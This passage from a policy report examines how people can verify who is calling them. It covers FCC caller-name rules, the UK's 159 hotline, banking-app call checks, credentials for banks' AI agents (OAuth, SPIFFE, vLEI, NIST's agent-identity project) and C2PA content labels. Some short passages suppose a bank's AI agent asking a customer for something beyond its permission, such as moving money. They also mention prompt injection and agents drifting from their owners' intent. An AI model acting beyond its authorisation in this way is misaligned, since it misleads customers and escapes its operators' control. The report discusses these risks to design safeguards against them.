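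The FCC also raises two alternatives: requiring every phone company to support RCD for all calls on its internet-based network, or requiring a verified name for an A-level attestation. The second would make an A more informative, but the FCC recognises that many honest calls, such as those made through resellers, could lose their A, making signing less useful to call filters. People with a reason to hide their names, such as staff at domestic violence shelters, might need an exemption from any of these rules.

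The National Consumer Law Center and three other consumer groups oppose the requirement for now. They argue that a false name is worse than no name because it gives people a false sense of security. They cite the 48% figure for illegal calls with an A, which TransUnion attributes to YouMail, a call-blocking company. The National Consumer Law Center's earlier *January 5, 2026 — Comments* (2026) notes that callers can rent phone numbers for temporary use. The groups want the FCC to first require better customer screening and more blocking of illegal calls.

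INCOMPAS objects that signing is a tool for phone companies and was not designed to tell the public whom to trust. It says a tick beside a name could make scam calls more successful. Yet it supports showing names through RCD if taking part is optional for callers. This distinction is less clear than INCOMPAS suggests, because the same phone company would sign both the attestation and the name. Separating the two protects customers only if the company checks names more carefully than it now checks numbers. INCOMPAS asks for a general reasonableness standard and opposes new checks on existing customers unless they choose to send a name.

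INCOMPAS also wants the FCC to require internet-based connections between phone companies first, because older networks drop RCD along with the signature. It says that 61% of signed calls lose their data this way, but it seems to have misread the figure. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance had correctly cited TransNexus' finding in a joint filing: 38.8% of calls arrived with a signature in October 2025. The other 61% include calls that nobody signed. Even in July 2026, when a higher share of calls arrived signed, nearly half of all calls could not have shown a name sent through RCD.

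As of early December 2026, the FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal. In its May 2026 notice, the FCC still described it as proposed and acknowledged that some call-branding services depend on how well phone companies verify their callers. The FCC's April 2026 proposed rules on identifying customers deal with that verification and are also pending.

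## Checks that the recipient starts: calling back and confirming in an app

Caller ID signatures, verified names and badges all help a customer judge whether an incoming call or message is genuine. The customer can avoid that judgement by hanging up and calling the bank on the number printed on their card. This works even if the first caller spoofed the bank's number, because spoofing changes the number that an incoming call displays but not where the network delivers calls to that number.

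By calling back, a customer can also find out whether the bank really wants what the caller asked for, which signatures don't establish. An employee can open the account and see whether the bank called, and why. But this works only if the customer chooses the contact channel, which the fraudsters chose in the Fideuram theft and Singapore's fake-official scams.

The main routes differ in who can use them and in what they cost the organisation.

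| Route | Who can use it | Main cost to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the bank card | Any customer with a phone | Staff to answer the calls |
| Shared hotline | Customers of member banks, if their phone company connects to it | Taking part in the scheme, plus the same staff |
| Restricted web domain | Anyone with a browser | Proving eligibility and moving old websites and email addresses |
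| Call status in a banking app | Customers with a smartphone and the app | Linking the bank's phone system to its app |
| Automatic check by the phone | Customers with a supported phone and the bank's app | The same link, plus work to connect it to the phone's software |

### Calling the number on the card

The standard advice is still to end the call, dial the number on the card and ask whether the bank called. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, tells people to verify unexpected requests through a phone number or app they already trust. Which?'s *Top 10 scam calls plaguing the UK* adds that people should use a different phone or wait at least 15 minutes before calling back, because a fraudster may be able to keep the line open after the victim hangs up. If the warning was real, waiting gives the thief more time to empty the account.

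The phone number has to come from a source the fraudster could not influence. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) filtered more than a million reports made by UK phone users over four months in 2024 down to 213,000 scam texts. Most of those that got past the networks' filters contained no link, and the study highlights an increase in texts that ask the recipient to call a number. Someone who calls may think they are checking the message, but the fraudster supplied the number. Search results and AI answers carry a similar risk, since they can repeat a false number from a page the bank doesn't control. Using the number printed on a bank card avoids this risk.

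A bank that phones a customer to check a payment may reach a fraudster who has diverted the customer's calls. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google planned to block apps from secretly turning on call forwarding on Pixel and some other phones, starting in early December 2026.

Callbacks mainly require staff time from the bank, and they require the most during a fraud campaign. If a campaign reaches 100,000 customers and 5% of them call to check, at six minutes a call, the bank needs 500 extra staff hours at short notice. Without them, frightened customers wait in a queue, and the fraudster can ring them again in the meantime. Banks do not appear to publish how many customers call back or how much fraud this prevents.

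### The UK's 159 hotline

With a shared hotline, people don't need to find the right number. In the UK, a customer who gets a suspicious call about money can hang up and dial 159, which connects them to their own bank. Stop Scams UK, an industry group, launched the service in September 2021 with banks and technology companies.

Use of the hotline has grown. Mobile UK (2022), the mobile networks' trade body, reported 75,000 calls in roughly the first six months, or about 400 a day. Stop Scams UK's *159 passes one million calls* puts the later rate at more than 1,600 a day. Some of the growth comes from new members, since the hotline now reaches 21 bank brands, which hold 99.2% of UK current accounts. A few phone companies still don't connect to it.

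These are the scheme's own figures, and they count calls. They don't show how many callers had been called by an impostor, or how many would have lost money without the hotline. The Co-operative Bank says it has received thousands of fraud-related calls through 159, but some may have come from people who had already paid. There appears to be no independent evaluation.

MoneyWeek's *159* notes that the hotline deals with banking scams, not pension or investment fraud, and that callers pay a charge set by their phone company. Mobile UK advises people to dial 159 even when the caller claims to be from the police. The bank can then say whether the account is in danger, but it can't confirm that the caller was a police officer.

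When the pilot began, Which? wrote in *Can the new 159 anti-fraud hotline stop impersonation scams* that a dedicated number could be effective, but asked whether banks would use it to justify reimbursing fewer victims. UK rules have since made reimbursement mandatory for many of these scams, which gives banks a stronger reason to want customers to call.

### Restricted government domains

On the web, a restricted domain does a similar job. In the United States, only government bodies can register names ending in .gov, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency checks that each applicant is eligible. Someone who receives a text about unpaid tax can ignore its link and type in the tax office's .gov address. The ".gov" has to be at the end of the domain name, since anyone can put "gov" elsewhere in a name.

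The checks on applicants can fail. In 2019, when a different agency ran the register, a researcher obtained a .gov name by posing as the mayor of a small town. A hacked page on a real government site would also keep its .gov address.

The larger weakness is probably that many legitimate organisations don't use restricted domains. Many local governments and toll operators use .com or .org addresses, so a driver who gets a text about an unpaid toll can't treat the lack of .gov as a sign of fraud. Banks have their own restricted ending, .bank, but many customers know their bank by a .com address. Nobody appears to have measured how much fraud restricted domains prevent.

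### Confirming a call in a banking app

Banking apps can show customers whether a caller is really from the bank while the call is still in progress. The British bank Monzo introduced this check in September 2023. According to Monzo's *Making it clear when we’re on a call with you* (2023), a customer who opens the app during a call should see a banner at the top of the home screen showing whether they are talking to Monzo. If they aren't, Monzo advises them to hang up and tap the banner to report the call. Monzo also promises never to call without first arranging it in the app's chat, so customers can recognise a suspicious call without checking the banner if they haven't arranged one.

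The status is reliable only if the bank tracks every call its staff make. The Android Developers Blog (2024) describes how Monzo connected its in-house phone system to its app. A bank that uses several outside call centres would have more systems to connect, and any it missed would make real calls look fraudulent. The customer's phone also needs to be online. Finextra's *Monzo tackles impersonation scams with new status call feature* reports that the app otherwise advises against answering anyone who claims to be from Monzo.

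Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank) uses a different design, CallerCheck. An employee on the phone triggers a notification in the customer's app confirming that the bank is calling, according to CommBank (2023). The bank starts this check, although a customer can ask for it. An impostor can't send the notification, but the customer has to notice that it never came, and people are poor at noticing when such signals are missing. Monzo's explicit "we're not talking to you" message should be harder to overlook.

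Revolut (2026) launched its own banner in January. It appears when a customer opens the app during a call, including a call made through another app. It is on by default for iPhone users, but Android users have to enable it. Banners like these have an advantage over a hotline because a victim who is about to transfer money usually has to open the banking app, and so sees the warning without deciding to check anything.

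The published savings are weak evidence of how well these features work. *CBA cuts scam losses for customers* (2024) estimates that NameCheck, a separate CommBank feature that compares a payee's name with the account details, prevented more than A$40 million in scam payments in a year. CommBank customers' scam losses have fallen by 76% from their peak around the start of 2023, according to Martin in *CBA scam losses drop 76%*. But the bank introduced several measures over that period and spent more than A$900 million on fraud, scams, financial crime and cyber threats in the 2025 financial year alone, so CallerCheck's contribution can't be isolated from the total. Revolut says its systems saved customers over £600 million in 2024, before the banner existed. No independent evaluation of the three banks' call checks appears to exist.

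### Letting the phone make the check

A newer Android feature, "verified financial calls", removes the customer's decision altogether. Google began introducing it in 2026 with Revolut and two Brazilian banks, Itaú and Nubank. Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A call arrives that appears to come from the bank.
2. The phone queries the bank's app, which the customer must have installed and signed in to.
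3. If the app confirms that the bank isn't calling, the phone ends the call.

A bank can also list numbers it never calls from, and the phone then ends any incoming call that shows one of them. Banco do Brasil has listed its main customer line. The bank says the feature blocked more than 77,000 calls in its first week (Máximo, 2026, *BB e Google bloqueiam mais de 77 mil chamadas fraudulentas*).

That is about 11,000 calls a day for a bank with more than 80 million customers. With that many calls, fraudsters were almost certainly forging the number often. The count doesn't measure prevented frauds, because one person may have received several of the calls and many people would have ignored them. Fraudsters can also switch to another number and still claim to be from the bank. This may not trigger the feature, which targets calls that display a bank's number.

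Google's descriptions also leave some doubt about what happens when the app gives no clear answer. In the May announcement, the phone ends a call once the app confirms that the bank isn't calling. In Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*, the phone ends a call whenever the bank can't confirm that the call is genuine. During a fault in the bank's systems, the first rule would let forged calls through and the second would cut off real ones.

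The automatic check needs Android 11 or later, and call status needs a smartphone, so customers who bank by landline can use neither. The list of numbers that a bank never calls from could protect them too if phone companies enforced it inside the network, as Singapore's do for emergency hotlines.

### Whether people under pressure check

Every check that relies on the customer has the same bottleneck. Let *c* be the share of targeted customers who try to check, *r* the share of those who reach the real bank, and *a* the share of those who then act on the answer. Among frauds that would otherwise succeed, the check stops

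*c* × *r* × *a*

With invented values of 10%, 95% and 90%, it stops 8.6% of them. A perfect route (*r* = 100%) would raise this to only 9.0%, but doubling the number of people who check would raise it to 17.1%.

Fraudsters try to influence *c* and *a*. They create urgency and, according to the Android Developers Blog, use it to persuade people to disable safeguards and ignore warnings. Monzo warns customers that a caller may blame a technical fault for what the app shows, and tells them to hang up on anyone who does.

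Recent trials of training and warnings haven't measured *c*. *ShieldUp!* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 3,000 people in India. One group played a game about scams for about 15 minutes, another watched awareness videos and read safety tips, and a third played an unrelated game. The researchers tested how well participants could tell scams from genuine situations before the session, straight after it and 21 days later. Recognising a scam in a test is easier than interrupting a caller who says you are losing your savings.

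*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) comes closer to a real call. Three groups received a simulated call from a false investigator, who eventually asked for an account balance. The control group got no warnings, while others saw AI-based alerts. The researchers measured, among other things, whether participants intended to end the call. But they told everyone beforehand that they might be about to see a scam, and nobody's own money was at stake. Intending to hang up is also only half of the advice, since the customer still has to contact the bank in case the problem is real.

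Google has tested a warning on real calls. It appears when someone opens a participating financial app while sharing their screen during a call with a number that isn't in their contacts. The user can end the call with one tap or wait 30 seconds to continue. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* credits the UK pilot with helping thousands of people end potentially costly calls. Google gives no comparison group, so some of them might have hung up without the warning.

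No published trial appears to show whether advice to hang up and check makes people do it. Stop Scams UK could test this fairly cheaply by advertising the 159 hotline in randomly chosen regions, then comparing calls to it and reported losses with those in the other regions.

### When an AI agent answers the bank's line

Google's help page tells users that calling the number on their card connects them to "an actual bank employee". That will become less likely as banks put AI agents on their phone lines. A customer who dials the right number will still reach the bank's own agent rather than an impostor's, but that agent's answer may be wrong.

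An AI agent could remove one of the main weaknesses of calling back, because it can answer thousands of people at once. But its errors would matter more here than in most customer service. A customer who is wrongly told that a fraudulent call is real loses their last protection and may trust the caller more than before, while one who is wrongly told that a real call is fraudulent may ignore a theft in progress. At 159's rate of 1,600 calls a day, an agent that was wrong in 1% of calls would mislead 16 people a day.

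The agent therefore needs to look up the bank's record of outgoing calls instead of judging whether the customer's story sounds plausible. When it finds no clear record, it should say so and pass the customer to a person.

Calling back can mislead a customer even when the bank's records are correct. Suppose one of the bank's AI agents called a customer and wrongly asked them to move money, and the system logged the call as genuine. If the customer called back, a second AI agent would find the entry and correctly confirm that the bank had called. A human employee might notice that the bank never makes such requests. To catch the error automatically, the bank would have to record what the first agent was allowed to ask for, and the second agent would have to check the request against that record.

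## Credentials for an AI agent that acts for an organisation

A bank that records what each of its AI agents may ask for can also share that information with customers in a form their phones can check. This is usually a credential, a signed statement about its holder. Companies already use most of the necessary parts in their own systems or on the web, but no bank or government appears to have combined them into something a customer's phone could check during a call.

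### What the agent has to prove

When an agent contacts someone for a bank, the recipient's software needs answers to five questions:

- Which legal entity does the agent act for? A brand name is not enough, partly because one banking group can own dozens of companies.
- Which agent is it? A bank may run several agents with different jobs, and many copies of each.
- What may it do?
- Until when may it do this?
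- Has the bank withdrawn the credential since issuing it?

Identifying an agent can mean identifying the software or one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports from a recent IETF meeting that standards developers have not always been precise about this difference. A customer has little use for the number of a particular copy, but the bank's investigators need it because one copy may have received bad instructions while the others work properly.

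In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session with Claude 3. Anyone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact to shut it down. They compare this to aviation, where an identifier can single out one Boeing 747 and also lead to information about the whole type. They argue that identifiers are most warranted where a system could have a large impact, for example by making financial transactions or contacting real people, both of which a bank's phone agent may do. They set out a framework and a possible implementation, but report no trial with users.

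*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes an agent's identifier from two related tools. Identity binding links the agent's actions to a person or company that the law can hold responsible, and certification supports claims about how the agent behaves. Identity binding matters most to a bank's customer because it determines who must remedy a mistake.

Flanagan points out that a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. A bank's customer also needs to know who granted the authority, because permission to discuss a payment is useless if it comes from the wrong bank.

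### A call about a suspect payment

Suppose Example Bank has put a £480 card payment on hold and wants an AI agent to ask the customer about it. The design below combines published techniques into one possible system. Before the call, the bank gives the agent a credential with these main fields:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Example Bank plc, with its company identifier | Shows who is responsible |
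| Agent | Fraud-call agent, copy 212 | Lets the bank trace the call to one running copy |
| Agent's public key | A long number | Ties the credential to the holder of the matching secret key |
| Delegated by | Card fraud team | Shows which part of the bank gave permission |
| Recipient | A code for this customer's phone | Prevents use with another customer |
| Permitted action | Ask whether the customer made payment 8841 | Limits what the agent may request |
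| Valid | 14:05 to 14:15 | Limits how long the permission lasts |
| Status | A credential number and a web address | Lets the phone see whether the bank has withdrawn it |
| Signature | Example Bank's | Shows that the bank issued the credential and nobody altered it |

The call then goes as follows:

1. The agent's software asks the bank's authorisation server for permission to make the call. The server confirms that the bank deployed this copy of the agent and that the payment is on hold, then signs the credential.
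2. The agent dials the customer. An ordinary voice line has no field for a credential, so the agent's software sends it over the internet to the bank's app on the customer's phone.
3. The app replies with a random number *n*. The agent's software signs *n*, the credential and the details of the call with its secret key, and the app checks the result with the public key in the credential. Someone who had only copied the credential could not produce this signature.
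4. The app checks the bank's own signature, the recipient, the times and the status.
5. The app shows the bank's name and asks whether the customer paid £480 to a named shop, with buttons for yes and no.
6. The customer presses "no" and the bank cancels the payment. The bank and the app each keep the credential, the question and the signed answer.

If the customer later calls back, whoever answers can compare what the customer heard with what the credential allowed. Without the credential, a second AI agent could not make this check.

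Each link in the chain of delegation can remove permissions but cannot add any. The agent's permissions on this call are therefore those that appear at every level:

bank ∩ fraud team ∩ agent ∩ this call

For example, if the bank can refund payments but its fraud team can't, the team's agent can't either. Likewise, the credential stops working at the earliest of the expiry times.

A short-lived credential limits the harm from theft. If a thief copies both the credential and the secret key at a random moment, a ten-minute credential has five minutes left on average, and a one-year credential has six months. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) by SpruceID, which sells credential software, recommends giving the agent a lasting identity, so that the bank can trace what it did, and separate short-lived permissions for each task.

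The lasting identity needs a way to be cancelled early. One method SpruceID supports is a published status list with one bit for each credential, set to 0 if the credential is valid and 1 if it is withdrawn. The app downloads the whole list, so the bank does not learn which credential the app is checking. A list of a million credentials takes 125 kilobytes before compression. Such a list is of little use for the ten-minute permission because the app's copy may be older than the permission.

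The example avoids one problem because the bank's app can come with the bank's public key built in. A customer without the app, or someone hearing from a toll agency for the first time, would need another way to find out who a key belongs to.

### Requests made in speech

Access controls normally apply when one piece of software uses another. If the agent has no permission to make transfers, the bank's payment system blocks any transfer it attempts. No comparable control limits what the agent can say to the customer. An agent that cannot move £5,000 itself can still ask the customer, who has full authority over the account, to move it.

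This limits how far standards designed for access to computer systems can help. A reader made a similar point in a comment on *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), arguing that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

A bank could respond by having its app accept requests only as structured data. In the example, the app builds its question from the action the credential permits, and it has no screen for a request to move savings. The bank could then tell customers to act only on requests that appear in the app. A customer might still obey a spoken request and make the transfer separately, so this works only if people learn the rule. Earlier experiments with security indicators suggest that many would not.

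### Help from the recipient's own AI assistant

An AI assistant on the customer's phone could listen to the call and judge whether what the agent asks for falls within what its credential allows. Ordinary software, rather than the assistant, should still check the signatures, since that calculation has a definite answer.

Even a good assistant might raise too many false alarms. Suppose a bank's agents make 10,000 calls a day and exceed their permission in 10 of them. An assistant that catches 90% of these and wrongly objects to 1% of the other calls would give 9 correct warnings and about 100 false ones. Customers would soon ignore its warnings. It would do better to warn only about a few clear violations, such as a request for a passcode or a transfer.

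The closest existing service, Android's verified financial calls, confirms that a bank is calling but not what the caller is authorised to request. Call-screening features on iPhones and Google's Pixel phones can ask unknown callers for their name and reason for calling, but an impostor can give false answers.

The assistant might also answer the call itself. The bank's agent could then send its request as data instead of speech, but the bank would need proof that the assistant may speak for the customer. The customer would have to delegate some authority to the assistant, perhaps to confirm small payments but not to approve transfers. If the assistant passed every decision back to the customer, it could cause what NIST calls consent fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them.

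### SPIFFE and OAuth

Inside the bank, the authorisation server must identify the program requesting a credential. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard that gives each running program a verifiable name, such as spiffe://bank.example/fraud-calls. Its companion program, SPIRE, checks the machine and the software running on it. If they match what the bank has registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate for that name, so the bank doesn't have to store a password in the agent's files, where someone might find it.

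Large companies, including Uber, have used SPIFFE for years to identify ordinary software. It works well inside a company because the company runs both ends of the connection, but a customer's phone has no list showing which SPIFFE names belong to real banks. An IETF group called WIMSE is working on identities that hold across different systems. Sheffer (2026) announced a revised WIMSE draft in which programs sign the web requests they send each other.

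OAuth controls what a program may do. For example, it lets people give a calendar app access to their email without sharing their password. An authorisation server issues the app a token, a short piece of data that usually represents a named set of rights for a limited period. The email service checks the token before releasing any data. OAuth also underlies access control in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

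An extension to OAuth can record the agent separately from the party it acts for. The bank's logs can then show that copy 212 acted for the fraud team, instead of making it look as if an employee did the work. NIST warns that people often share their own passwords with agents, which makes it impossible to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted.

Common tokens have two other weaknesses that matter for agents. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST recommends methods such as DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession), which require the holder to also prove that it has a secret key, much as the agent does in step 3 of the example. Tokens also tend to grant broad rights, such as access to all payments. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can limit these rights to one action on one payment. Transaction Tokens, still in development, are meant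 to carry such limits along when one agent passes work to another.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, links the two and sets out what the agent may do, so that a service can trace each action back to a person. The paper also proposes translating ordinary-language instructions into access rules that software can enforce and people can audit.

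The framework starts from a person who delegates to an agent. If a bank's fraud team delegated instead, an outsider would need proof that the team can speak for the bank. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South's longer report for the OpenID Foundation (which maintains OpenID Connect), also covers registries of agents and trust between organisations. An OpenID Foundation (2026) group, replying to a NIST request for information, describes a gap between what people expect of identity systems for agents and what companies have put in place.

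SpruceID objects that OAuth slows agents down when a person has to approve each new connection. It also argues that OAuth and SPIFFE do not fully cover chains of delegation, or permissions that outsiders can check offline. These criticisms support the product SpruceID sells, but the one about outsiders applies to the bank's call, because the customer's phone is outside the bank and has no account on its authorisation server.

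### Signed web requests and agent descriptions

Web Bot Auth is an IETF project that lets automated programs prove to websites who operates them. Until now, websites have mostly relied on the name a program gives for itself, which anyone can copy. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the operator publishes a public key at a fixed address on its own domain and signs each request with the matching secret key. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) defines the format of the key list and a "Signature-Agent" field that gives the list's address.

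Some companies already use the method, although the standard is unfinished. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, Cloudflare checks such signatures for the websites it protects, and Visa has built a scheme on the method to help shops recognise customers' shopping agents. According to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the specification became an official working-group draft only on 1 September 2026, so details may still change.

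A valid signature connects the request to a domain, as DKIM does for email, so requests from lookalike domains can also pass. The method covers only web requests, so it could help a bank's agent that fills in a form on a supplier's website, but not one that phones a customer.

A further problem, described in Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), is that websites see the company running an agent but not the person using it. If one user of a popular agent misbehaves, a site may have to block everyone who uses it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now act against a single account through a "Hashed User ID". A new coalition plans to take agent identity to the IETF, but has not named its members. Banks that hire an outside company to run their agents would face a similar problem, because the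 company's signature would not show which client an agent was working for.

An agent can also have a published description, which other software reads before dealing with the agent. The best-known format is the agent card in Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation. The card lists the agent's name, provider, skills and accepted login methods, and its publisher can sign it. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a similar card for Web Bot Auth, with an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. A June revision reuses OAuth's fields for registering software.

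A publisher can sign a card that contains false claims, and even an accurate card describes only what an agent does in general. It does not show that the bank approved this call to this customer, so the agent would still need a credential for the task.

Other proposals would create directories of agents. The internet company GoDaddy has suggested an Agent Name Service based on domain names. An individual's draft in the IETF's archive proposes a hierarchy of registries, each of which would issue agents a standard identity document. Anyone can submit such a draft, so its presence there does not mean the IETF supports it.

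### Credentials tied to company registers

A stranger can't reliably use any of these methods to find out which company an agent acts for. The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI) is meant to make this possible. It builds on the LEI, a 20-character code that identifies more than two million companies and other bodies, mainly for financial reporting. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees both.

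A vLEI is a digital credential, and a checker can follow its chain of signatures:

1. GLEIF authorises a small number of issuers.
2. An issuer checks a company's LEI and the people who represent it, then gives the company a credential.
3. The company can have further credentials issued to people in particular roles, such as a head of compliance.

Example Bank could add a link from such a role to its fraud-call agent. A phone that stored only GLEIF's public key could then follow the chain from GLEIF to the agent. The code also distinguishes between two companies with the same name. Extended Validation certificates in web browsers failed to make that difference visible to people. But customers know a company by its brand, not its 20-character code, so the phone would still need a reliable list that matches brands to codes.

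The European Banking Authority has piloted vLEIs for signing banks' reports to regulators. Consumer use is still some way off, and no major phone maker appears to check vLEIs on incoming calls. In *Agents are going rogue*, McConvey (2026) names GLEIF among the organisations developing ways to verify AI agents and their authority. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its login standards, is another.

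| Building block | Question it answers | Use so far | What a bank's call still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Which program is running? | Companies' internal systems | A reason for outsiders to trust the name |
| OAuth | What may it do, and for whom? | Widespread on the web and with AI tools | A way for the customer's phone to check the rights |
| Web Bot Auth | Who operates the program sending this web request? | Some AI agents and website-protection services | Support for phone calls |
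| Signed agent descriptions | What does the agent do, and who provides it? | Early use between companies' agents | Proof that the description is true |
| vLEI | Which registered organisation is responsible? | Early use and pilots in business reporting | Support in phones and a link to familiar brands |
| Whole chain, from company to permitted request | All five questions | None found | A shared standard and a first user |

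### What the checks reveal about customers

Making agents easy to identify can also make it easy to track the people they act for. Flanagan contrasts a browser that visits several airline websites with an agent looking for a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets its owner to a job interview without the employer knowing. No single company needs all of this information, but if the agent shows the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine what each of them knows.

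The credential exists to make the organisation identifiable, so banks and government agencies have less claim to privacy than their customers. If a customer's phone contacted a central service to check every call, the service's operator could learn where the customer banks, owes tax or receives medical treatment. Status lists avoid much of this. SpruceID also supports "pairwise" identifiers, which are different for each relationship, so the bank's code for the customer's phone in the example should mean nothing to any other company.

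The Hashed User ID raises the same issue. If an agent's operator computes a different value for each website, sites can block an abusive user without comparing records on everyone else. A single value for all sites would let them track users from one site to another.

### NIST's project

The main US government effort to bring these standards together covers only part of the problem. In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and asked for comments by 2 April. The paper proposes building an example system from commercial products and writing a practical guide to it. The project would look at how to identify agents, limit their rights, link them to the people they act for, log their actions and track the data they use.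 SPIFFE, OAuth and MCP are among the standards under consideration.

Much of the paper consists of questions about how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey what it intends to do, and how to reduce the damage from prompt injection, in which an outsider's text makes an agent follow the wrong instructions. The first question is close to the one the bank's customer needs answered, and NIST treated it as open in February.

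The paper limits the first phase to agents inside organisations, where the owner has more control over the agents and the systems they use. This is a sensible place to start, because a company can test both ends of a connection it owns. The three possible uses are office work, security analysis and software development. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The paper says later phases "could" cover public-facing agents, such as one that contacts a citizen, but the project has not committed to this.

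More than 600 formal responses arrived, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the programme entry for a conference talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper. In its August post, which draws on these responses, NIST argues that most of the problems are old ones, such as shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad access, and that existing standards provide a good foundation. Several readers commented that an agent can hold valid permissions at the start of a task and still drift away from what its owner intended.

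The August post acknowledges that consumer-facing uses are harder, and describes FIDO's work on linking agents to users as still in its early phases. For these uses, it mainly discusses companies that can't tell whether they are dealing with a customer or the customer's agent. When a bank's agent phones a customer, it is the customer who has to check who is calling, with far less technology and expertise than a company has.

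A separate NIST request about the security of AI agents drew similar proposals. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and others as supporting distinct credentials for agents, limited rights and very fast revocation. Several of these companies sell identity services, so their agreement partly reflects commercial interest. The summary also finds a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right basis but incomplete for agents.

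By mid-November 2026 the project had published a summary of the comments and was accepting further feedback on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of the concept paper's "AI".) The project had yet to publish a draft project description. Ten months after the concept paper, it does not appear to have a working demonstration. NIST had also published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), and finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse (NIST, 2026).

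### Agents that banks and governments already use

Banks and governments began using AI assistants before there was a standard for their credentials. Bank of America has offered its assistant, Erica, in its banking app since 2018. Commonwealth Bank of Australia put an AI voice bot on its incoming phone lines in 2025, and reversed a plan to cut 45 jobs after a dispute over whether the bot had reduced the workload. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used voice bots since 2022 to help callers set up payment plans. The British government has tested GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using official guidance.

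In each case a person contacts the organisation, so the channel identifies the agent. Erica's users have logged in to the bank's app, and IRS callers have dialled the tax office's number. The IRS bot checks the caller's identity before discussing an account but gives the caller no comparable way to check the bot's, which is reasonable when the caller chose the number.

If these agents started making calls, the channel would no longer identify them. A bank could partly make up for this through an app its customers already have. A tax office or toll agency often contacts people who have not installed its app, so their phones would need to recognise its credential without any earlier relationship. A restricted domain such as .gov could provide a starting point, but even within government, agencies may not be able to recognise one another's agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital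 IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US government has no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa.

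## Marking and disclosing AI-generated speech and text

An agent's credential shows whom the agent works for, while most laws and technical projects on AI-generated content deal with whether a machine produced the speech, text or picture. "A machine made this" can be true without "this organisation sent this", and vice versa.

### Why an AI label does not identify an impostor

A caller who claims to be from a bank can be human or AI, and genuine or an impostor. The table shows what the customer would learn in each case from a perfect AI label and from a perfect identity check.

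| Caller | AI label | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Bank employee | No label | From the bank |
| Bank's AI agent | AI | From the bank |
| Human fraudster | No label | Not from the bank |
| Fraudster's AI agent | AI | Not from the bank |

A label that marks speech or text as AI-generated does not distinguish a bank's own agent from a fraudster's. Khoury and Cerda (2026) argue in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* that companies now need to know whether an agent is authorised, not simply whether it is a bot. This is a notable concession about the limits of detection alone, because Pindrop sells tools for detecting voice fraud, including cloned voices.

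A label could even mislead customers. Suppose they receive 900 real calls and 100 impostor calls, AI makes half of the real calls but only a fifth of the impostor calls, and every AI call is labelled. Impostors make 20 of the 470 labelled calls (4%) and 80 of the 530 unlabelled calls (15%). A customer who hung up on every labelled call would reject 450 real calls to avoid 20 impostor calls. If fraudsters used AI for a larger share of their calls than banks did, labelled calls would be more likely than unlabelled ones to come from impostors, so the label's meaning changes as banks adopt the technology.

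An AI label is much more useful when a caller claims to be a particular person than when it claims only to be a bank's agent. In the Fideuram theft, the callers used the cloned voice of a well-known lawyer, and proof that the voice was machine-generated would have exposed them.

### What C2PA attaches to a file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for signed records of a file's origin and history. It calls these records Content Credentials. If a tax office wanted to sign a video about a new deadline, the process would go roughly like this:

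1. The office's software lists facts about the video, such as how staff made and edited it and whether they used AI.
2. The software adds a hash of the video, signs the whole record with a secret key and attaches it to the file. It can also get a time stamp from an outside service.
3. A viewer's software checks the signature, confirms that the signer's certificate is one that C2PA's trust list covers, and computes the hash again.

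If everything matches, the viewer learns who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA's *Content Credentials* bases trust in a record on the signer's identity. Any organisation that runs a certification authority can join the trust list if it meets the requirements, according to C2PA (2025).

The facts in the record are still only the signer's statements. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn that a valid record does not prove the content is true. They trust records from well-run cloud services more than those from an ordinary PC, whose owner can alter the signing software. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

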